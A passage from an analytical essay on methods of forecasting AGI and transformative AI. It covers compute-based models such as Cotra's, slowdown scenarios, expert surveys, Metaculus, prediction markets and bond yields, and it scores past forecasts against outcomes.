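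This argument is strong against the anchors but weak against the growth rates of spending, prices and algorithmic efficiency. Those can be measured, and when Cotra got one wrong, other people could show by how much. The re-run is consistent with this distinction, since it updated the growth rates from data but replaced the compute requirement with a new judgement.

It is also hard to judge how far Yudkowsky was right. As *Biological Anchors* pointed out in 2022, he had given few numbers, apart from a half-serious even-odds bet on 2030. He was right that AGI would probably come sooner than Cotra said. He expected this because he thought researchers would find a new paradigm before the brute-force method became affordable, and the two sides disagree about whether that has happened. The reply argues that it partly has. GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier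 generations had used about a hundred times their predecessor's, so much of the improvement must have come from reasoning models. Alexander thinks these models visibly bent the trend around 2024, but too little to count as the break Yudkowsky described. One commenter estimated that they gave the field about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Alexander has the stronger case here, because reasoning models still run on large networks trained with enormous compute.

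Admirers of the method disagree about which part failed. The defender of biological anchors in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thinks the original dates were too late mainly because the model ignored AI's help with AI research. That can't be the main reason for the years up to 2025, because AI gave researchers little help then and algorithms were already improving much faster than Cotra had assumed. It is a better explanation for 2026, given METR's findings at Anthropic.

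Another reader of Alexander's essay doubted that the algorithmic estimate caused the late date. The reader suggested that if Cotra had used a faster rate, she might have adjusted something else until the answer looked respectable again. Alexander replied that she had almost no choice of studies on algorithmic progress, and that her other measurable inputs were about right. The reader answered that her 2022 revision had moved the date ten years without simply raising that rate, so there were other inputs she could have adjusted. Nobody can rule out this kind of adjustment for the training requirement, as with Kokotajlo's spreadsheet, but a forecaster who shades a measured input leaves evidence of it.

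Transformative AI by Cotra's definition has not arrived, so both sides are judging her date against newer forecasts. If it arrives in the late 2020s, her model will have given that a probability of under 10%, which would be a poor result for a central estimate. Karnofsky reads the anchors as a bound that allows any earlier date, so an early arrival would not count against them, but it would not count much in their favor either.

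### What if compute grows more slowly?

A compute-based model lets forecasters estimate how much a chip shortage would delay AI, rather than just predict a delay, as a survey respondent can. This is useful in practice because several of Epoch AI's measurements suggest that training compute can't keep growing at its present rate.

| Quantity | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5-fold (90% interval 4 to 6) |
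| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips, latest year | 2.6-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |

The spending figures come from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which puts Anthropic's compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The capacity figure comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by taking a rising share of it. The leading companies still use a minority of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI expects that they could hold a much larger share within a few years. After that, their growth would depend on total chip production.

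Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute, but runs can't keep getting longer. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because newer chips and algorithms overtake them, and Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. Bigger investments also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent $30 million of computing almost immediately, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a $300 billion investment would require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

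*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* works out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. The argument has three steps. First, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Second, algorithms improve through experiments, so after an adjustment period their growth is proportional to the growth of experiment compute. Third, both time horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. Together these imply:

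future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth rates here are in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, it would drop from 0.70 to 0.40 OOMs a year, and a trend with a doubling time of seven months would then double about every twelve months if it slowed in proportion.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins.

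They tested the third step on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. These results support the formula over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models.

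The second step is much more doubtful. It makes experiment compute the only thing that improves algorithms, so AI researchers could not speed up progress however capable they became. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge that this rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute is hard to reconcile with the formula, unless Tadepalli is right that the company also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments. An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the equation. The result stays the same if growth in the research workforce slows along with growth in compute, but the delay shrinks if labour keeps growing, as it would if AI supplied it.

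The delay also depends on the starting pace. A working month is about 170 hours, just under four doublings above the 12-hour time horizon METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. At the recent pace of four months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027. That is before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the four-year delay would disappear. A delay could remain for longer tasks or at higher reliability.

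In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a company that has to do all its AI research and training with a tenth of the compute takes a median of about six times as long to make the same progress, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

The modellers had to rewrite an equation first. Most timelines models multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by the current efficiency of algorithms. A forecaster could enter the cut as a tenfold fall in that total, but the company would then lose an OOM of capability overnight, although it still has its best model. Or the forecaster could leave the total alone and slow only the additions. Each new algorithm would then improve all the FLOP the company had spent in the past, and progress would slow by only about half or less. The modified version counts each FLOP at the efficiency of the algorithms in use when the company spends it.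 For a tenfold cut, the slowdown is then approximately:

slowdown = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

Here r is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If ideas get no harder to find, the slowdown equals r, and if they get harder very quickly, it approaches the full factor of ten. With the invented values r = 4 and β = 1, progress takes about 6.3 times as long.

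The older equations had seemed adequate for forecasting dates because compute had always grown. They were badly wrong only when used to predict the effects of a sudden cut in compute.

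## What evidence do surveys and markets give instead?

A survey respondent who expects a war, a power shortage or strict regulation to delay AI can give a later date, and an investor who hears of a breakthrough can trade on it the same day. But neither a survey answer nor a bond price shows which considerations influenced it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey polls researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. For the first wave, in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers and got 352 replies (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, whether or not employers have adopted them.

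| Survey year | Even odds of machines winning at every task | Even odds of every occupation being automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 wave, puts the date when machines could do every occupation about 70 years after the date when they beat people at every task. This gap is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every occupation too. The order of the questions may explain part of it. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard case first is likely to make people name a later year.

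The form of the question also affects the answers. People asked for the chance that a milestone will arrive within a set number of years tend to imply later dates than people asked for the year by which it has, say, a 50% chance of having arrived. Grace and colleagues turn each person's answers into a probability curve, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year combines both kinds of answers and doesn't show how much respondents disagree. A 50% chance by 2047 could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the respondents are confident the milestone will arrive by then and the other half think it is a long way off.

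The choice of question changes the forecast date more than either date shifted between survey waves. These shifts are also hard to explain as a response to steady trends. The date for every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, while training compute grew enormously, and then moved about 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT.

Nearly four in five of the researchers contacted in 2016 did not reply, and those who did may have had stronger views about AI than the rest. Publishing in machine learning also doesn't make someone good at forecasting the field's progress.

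### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to fix some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in June 2025 with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports over 460,000 words of written reasons, so their answers are harder to dismiss as offhand.

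The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts for a demanding version of AGI. The system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Panellists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the probability at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

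These medians leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that included, experts gave roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their unconditional median is in the late 2050s.

The institute gave no earlier AGI dates for comparison, but it repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panellists used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individuals' answers moved much further, with 15% of participants going up and 11% going down by more than a point.

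The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are hard to reconcile. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a little over one doubling in eight months, but gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only another one and a quarter doublings, yet the forecasts imply that this would take at least three years. Different people may have supplied the two medians, and some may have expected progress to slow sharply. A compute model can't produce a mismatch like this by accident, since the same equations generate both forecasts. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that experts had expected for the year had already happened.

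Question wording has caused problems here too. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objects that these were the only options. Even the slow scenario included robots making coffee and unloading dishwashers in some homes, so respondents who expected less progress had no suitable option.

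titotal found a subtler mistake, described in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would eventually judge progress, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Suppose a panellist is certain that 60% of the panel will call progress slow and 40% will call it moderate. The correct answer is then 60 and 40, but this doesn't mean the panellist sees a 40% chance of moderate progress. The institute revised its report. The 2026 question avoids this confusion by asking for the probability of a majority, though its dates are still dates of agreement, which could come well after the system does.

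### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast when the first "general AI" will be announced. In the second half of 2026 their median was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. To qualify, a single system has to pass an adversarial Turing test, show general robotic ability and do well enough on a set of knowledge benchmarks, according to the summary in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). The question text reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system* allows a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts to settle the question. For "weakly general" AI, a lower standard without the robotics requirement, the Metaculus median was September 2027.

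These criteria could be met before or after the arrival of what most people mean by AGI. A system that does all office work might fail them for lack of robotics, and one that passes every test might still be unable to hold down most jobs. Manifold's play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, but too few people had traded in it for the figure to mean much.

The Metaculus median has moved a lot without any change in the question. A saved copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows a median of April 2030 in February 2025. A year later, a copy kept by Longterm Wiki showed April 2033, and within months the median was back in 2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so many Metaculus users probably changed their minds too. But the number of forecasters grew by about 400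 over the period, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) warns that an aggregate can move just because different people are forecasting. Metaculus is also popular in the effective altruist and LessWrong communities, where belief in early AGI is common.

### The trouble with betting on AGI

Metaculus users don't trade, so they have no financial incentive to correct a median that looks wrong. Prediction market traders do have an incentive to correct prices, and for an event a few weeks away their bets should push the price close to the probability, but the price tracks the probability much less closely for AGI.

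One reason is that a distant bet ties up the stake for years. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, and a trader thinks the chance is 60%. If safe bonds pay 5% a year, a dollar paid in nine years is worth about 64 cents today. The trader should then pay at most 39 cents for "yes" and 26 cents for "no". Since the two sides together cost a dollar, this trader has no reason to trade while the "yes" price is between 39 and 74 cents. With few people willing to trade, a handful of bets can set the price. An exchange can solve this part of the problem by paying interest on stakes.

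A prediction market can't do much about how AGI would change the value of the winnings. If AGI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar will matter far less, and if it kills everyone, the dollar won't matter at all. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 60% chance and values a dollar after AGI at a fifth of a dollar without it. Ignoring interest, a "yes" contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives is worth 0.6 × 0.2 = $0.12 to the trader, and a "no" contract that pays $1 if it doesn't is worth $0.40. The trader is indifferent between them when "yes" costs 0.12 ÷ 0.52, or 23 cents. A market full of such traders could settle at 23%.

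### Why expecting AI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this problem to measure expectations of transformative AI. If people expect money to be worth less to them after transformative AI, they should already be less willing to save it, so long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high.

Take someone who expects AI to make them much richer in 20 years. An extra dollar will do less for them then than it would now, so they want to save less, or borrow and spend today. Most other people want to do the same, but every borrower needs a lender, so the interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Expecting extinction has a similar effect, because savings are useless to the dead. The standard formula, which their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) uses, is:

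r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is expected growth in consumption. The constant γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and ρ measures people's impatience, including the yearly risk of death. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the threshold used here for transformative AI, gives 31%.

Nobody should expect to see 31% on a bond today, even if many investors believe in transformative AI. Suppose they are certain that growth will jump from 1% to 30% in 20 years. A 30-year bond then covers 20 years at 2% and ten at 31%, which averages almost 12%. If they think the jump has only a 50% chance, the yield is about 4%, not the 7% halfway between 2% and 12%. This is because nearly all of the bond's value comes from the futures in which growth stays ordinary and the money is still useful. If money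 is close to worthless after transformative AI, the general rule is:

rise in yield ≈ −ln(1 − p) ÷ T

where p is the probability that transformative AI has remade the economy before the bond matures, and T is the bond's length in years.

| Probability before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year yield | Rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
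| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

In January 2023, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely in that period or were badly underestimating it. The table suggests that low rates are good evidence against investors being confident that transformative AI is coming, but weak evidence against their giving it a 10% chance, especially over long periods. Ten-year yields are better evidence about short timelines.

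The theory has some support in ordinary times. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues describe this pattern as only suggestive, since the observations overlap. They also found a similar link between real rates and professional growth forecasts across many countries. None of these data include growth near 30%.

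They prefer interest rates to share prices, even though investors discuss AI mostly in terms of shares. Profits would rise in a boom, but higher interest rates would make distant profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing. Share prices could therefore rise or fall. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, makes the same argument.

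### Objections to the interest-rate argument

The formula depends on how useful an extra dollar will be, not on growth itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar could stay valuable however rich everyone becomes, and people would have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept this exception and another for people who care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', since growth that lifts everyone equally would leave them no better off. In both cases, a fear of extinction would still raise interest rates.

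Uncertainty can even push interest rates down. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or take their job may save more as insurance, because the possibility of losing out can matter more to them than the average outcome.

Another objection is that informed investors have no good way to correct the market. According to *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a bet on short timelines only ties up money until the money is no longer useful. A sensible investor who expects AI soon will spend more instead, but no individual can spend enough to move the interest rate. Rates would therefore reflect what the typical saver believes rather than what the best-informed investors know, and the typical saver may have thought very little about transformative AI.

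This is a bit overstated. An investor can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors come to share their view, which could be years before AI changes the economy. But the bet then depends on when those investors change their minds, and someone who is right about AI can run out of money before they do.

### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether bond investors react to AI news. They compared US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If good news about AI raises expected growth, yields should rise.

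Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around AI model releases. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields were still lower six weeks later. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that moved Metaculus's median forecast date for general AI earlier, but not around the 13 that moved it later.

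Thirty events is a small sample, and by 2025 the releases came so close together that their effects overlapped. Using 15 trading days on each side of a release, a pattern as strong as the overall one would appear by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, it would appear about 13% of the time. The result for the 17 faster releases is stronger (under 1% with the shorter window and 4% with the longer one). It remains statistically significant if any one date is dropped, but not if certain pairs or trios are.

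The simplest version of the theory implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, this adds up to 1.5 points, most of rich countries' normal growth. Alternatively, each release could have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Either would be an odd conclusion for investors to draw from surprisingly good models.

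Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI might enrich shareholders while people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income and therefore save more. The gains might go mainly to the wealthy, who save much of what they get. Or faster growth might make government debt safer, but the cost of insuring against an American default didn't move as this explanation would predict. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously and that the data can't show which explanation is right.

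Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One possible reason is that open models spread the gains more widely, though there are few such releases to test this. If the direction of the change depends on who benefits, a forecaster can't infer an AI timeline from interest rates without knowing how investors expect the gains to be shared.

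### The rise in real yields in 2026

Real yields have risen a great deal since then, and the 10-year US rate reached 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, puts the increase over the past year at about one percentage point and says that a November auction of 10-year inflation-linked bonds had the highest yield since 2002. This rise is compatible with the fall in yields around releases, because a yearly trend includes many influences that a window of a few weeks is meant to filter out.

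Chow and colleagues predicted a move in this direction, and by the table above, a new 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years would raise the 10-year rate by about one point. But the rise also has more ordinary explanations. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about twice as much as in all of 2025, while governments were also borrowing heavily. Investors demand higher returns to hold so much debt. AI is partly responsible, but companies can push up rates by borrowing to build data centres even if no bondholder believes that AGI is near.

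Jamie McGeever, a Reuters columnist, put more weight on growth in *Can Wall Street keep partying while bond markets burn?* (2026). Expected inflation had not jumped, which suggested to him that investors were pricing in a stronger economy. He also noted that the extra return investors demand for holding long-term debt, which can rise for reasons unrelated to growth, was at a 12-year high.

Strategists at the bank ING tried to separate these causes. Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge* reports their estimate that AI accounts for about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields. They attribute roughly 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity and 25% to corporate borrowing. By early October the ordinary 10-year yield had risen 1.2 percentage points in 2026, so hopes for AI productivity would explain about 0.17 points. Even if all of that came from people expecting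 transformative AI, the probability they assign to it arriving within ten years would have risen by less than two percentage points.

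## How do the three families compare when their forecasts are set side by side?

By late 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in about 2050. Dates like these make it hard to compare methods because they refer to different events and come from people with different information. A better way to compare methods would be to ask the same people for both a direct forecast and the inputs to a compute model.

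The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, came close to this. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of them on AI and others on threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. Participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and forecast many things, including the price of computing, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms. Hadshar later put the group's forecasts into Cotra's model and Epoch AI's Direct Approach. The organisers had also asked participants directly, at the end of the tournament, how likely AGI and transformative AI were.

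### The same forecasters in two models

| Model and inputs | Median | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, her own inputs | about 2050 | 46% | not given | 78% |
| Cotra's model, superforecasters' inputs | about 2090 | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI's inputs | 2036 | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Direct Approach, experts' inputs | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters' inputs | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 66% |

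The superforecasters' inputs delay the median by about 40 years in Cotra's model and 29 years in the Direct Approach. (One sentence in Hadshar's account of the Direct Approach gives 35% and 46% for 2070 instead of 53% and 65%. This is probably a slip, since a separate calculation there gives 54% and 64%.)

The tournament had no question about the training requirement, so each model kept its own. Hadshar also kept Epoch AI's projections of hardware prices in the Direct Approach, because no tournament question matched them. The same people's forecasts lead to 2090 in one model and 2065 in the other, largely because of inputs that the tournament didn't cover.

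The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions that Hadshar used for Cotra's model. The model gives a median of about 2065 with the fastest inputs they considered plausible, and a date after 2100 with the slowest.

### The inputs against the record

Most of the 40-year delay in Cotra's model comes from its inputs for how fast spending grows and how fast computing gets cheaper. The last column below uses the measurements in Alexander's retrospective and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

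| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | About $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022, hundreds of millions by mid-2026 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 1 year since 2023 |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Halving time of the compute needed, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 0.6 years |

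The superforecasters' $35 million was already too low before the tournament ended. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had spent about $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022. GPT-4's cost was still unclear in October, which partly excuses the error. If the cost of the largest run had doubled every year after GPT-4, it would have reached about $250 million at the end of 2024 and $500 million a year later. On that rough calculation, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of seven and Cotra was too high by a factor of two.

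Their growth rate was a bigger mistake. If $35 million doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $300 million in 2050, but developers were already spending about that much by mid-2026. The experts started from a better figure, $60 million, but expected it to grow only about 6% to 20% a year. Epoch AI had extrapolated growth of 34% to 91% a year from past spending.

Cotra asked how much a company would pay if it thought transformative AI was within reach, and worked back from there. Hadshar found that many tournament forecasters instead took the current training cost and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. Starting from the present and expecting moderate change is sensible for most short-range questions, but it works badly for a quantity that doubles every year.

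The superforecasters' forecasts imply that by 2050 a developer could afford a training run of about 2×10²⁸ FLOP. Cotra's own inputs imply about 2×10³², four orders of magnitude more, and spending accounts for roughly four-fifths of that difference. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, the largest run will pass the superforecasters' 2050 figure before the end of 2027.

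The superforecasters predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did and were closer to the truth. The comparison is loose because they were forecasting efficiency at image classification, while Cotra was estimating a rate for transformative AI. Like Cotra, they started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. Some tournament teams extended that trend. Others noticed that nobody was submitting new entries to OpenAI's public list of efficiency records and inferred that researchers had lost interest in efficiency. The list covered image classifiers and turned out to be a poor guide to progress in language models.

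A halving time of 1.6 years is about 0.19 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. This is faster than Cotra's 0.09 to 0.15 but less than half of the 0.40 that Epoch AI used, so using the tournament's rate of algorithmic progress gives an earlier date in Cotra's model and a later one in the Direct Approach. Epoch AI could draw on a study from December 2022, after the tournament had closed.

The dates of 2090 and 2065 are weak evidence that transformative AI is far off, because they come from two compute models whose inputs were too slow.

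### From 35% to 3.75%

When the organisers asked superforecasters directly, the answers were far lower than either model's output.

| Probability | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2070, Direct Approach with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, Cotra's model with their inputs | 35% | not given |
| AGI by 2070, stated directly | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, stated directly | 3.75% | 16% |
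| World output growing by more than 15% in a year, by 2100, stated directly | 3% | 10% |

Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The organisers defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output in some year exceeds the previous record by more than 15%. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world about as profoundly. Cotra's model estimates the chance that a developer can afford enough compute to train transformative AI, which is narrower than either definition.

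The superforecasters' figures fall by a factor of 2.7 between Cotra's model and AGI, and by another factor of 3.5 between AGI and 15% growth. In proportional terms, slightly more than half of the gap is between AGI and 15% growth, both of which the superforecasters judged directly, so that part has nothing to do with compute. The experts saw a closer link between these two events. They gave 15% growth about two-thirds of the probability they gave AGI, while the superforecasters gave it less than a third. These ratios are rough because each figure is the median answer to a separate question.

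Slow economic adaptation may explain some of the lower figure for growth, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates the date when a capability first exists from the dates when firms deploy it and when it changes the economy. Electricity, for example, took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. A forecaster could therefore expect AGI in the 2060s and rapid growth only after 2070. But if delay were the main reason, the probability of rapid growth should be much higher by 2100, and the superforecasters put it at 3%. Most of them apparently doubted that AI would make the world economy grow that fast this century.

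The drop from 35% to 13% is more likely to reflect doubts about the model. A superforecaster could think that AGI needs more compute than Cotra assumed, or that developers might have enough compute and still not know how to build AGI. On the second view, 13% would mean about a 37% chance of AGI by 2070 if the compute is affordable. Hadshar infers from the participants' comments that they probably wouldn't have accepted the model's assumptions. But nobody asked them how much compute they thought training AGI would take, so we can't tell from the data which assumption they rejected.

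Some answers were also incoherent. The median probability of 15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, and the experts' figure fell further, from 16% to 10%. The longer period includes the shorter one, so if everyone had answered consistently, the median for 2100 would be at least as high as the median for 2070. If the same people answered both questions, some of them contradicted themselves.

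The form of the question also mattered. About 26% of superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, but 38% agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't plausibly explain gaps that large.

Contradictions this large suggest that people had not worked out their direct answers carefully, though they don't explain a tenfold gap between a model and a direct answer. The modelled probabilities are at least consistent across years, but this doesn't make them right. Both sets of figures may also have the same weakness, since someone who expects the largest training run of 2050 to cost $300 million will probably also predict slow AI progress when asked directly.

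### Which forecasts have come true so far?

Many short-range forecasts now have known outcomes. Most of these forecasts are about benchmark scores and company revenue, and a few are about when specific achievements would happen. None of the outcomes tests the forecasts of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. AI did much better than participants had expected on three benchmarks, which tested competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and long-text comprehension. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and AI experts 8.6%. Across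 these four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%.

Although the superforecasters underestimated change in some fields, both they and the experts expected too much progress in climate technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

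Members of either group typically didn't beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the rule either. This is mildly encouraging for compute models, which extend trends in spending, prices and efficiency. However, the rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so its success doesn't show that it would predict the arrival of a new technology.

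A more recent group of forecasters did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Many were early in their AI careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table includes some of their forecasts and others that Todd (2026) scored in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

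| What was at issue | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
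| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

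The AI Digest respondents were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave them a starting figure for OpenAI that was several months old. But many also expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, when it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given only about $19 billion. The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

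Scores like these are a poor way to decide whose AGI date to believe. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about how much a high score has to do with AGI. Cotra came third, even though the date her model gave in 2020 now looks too late. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and views about long-term risks.

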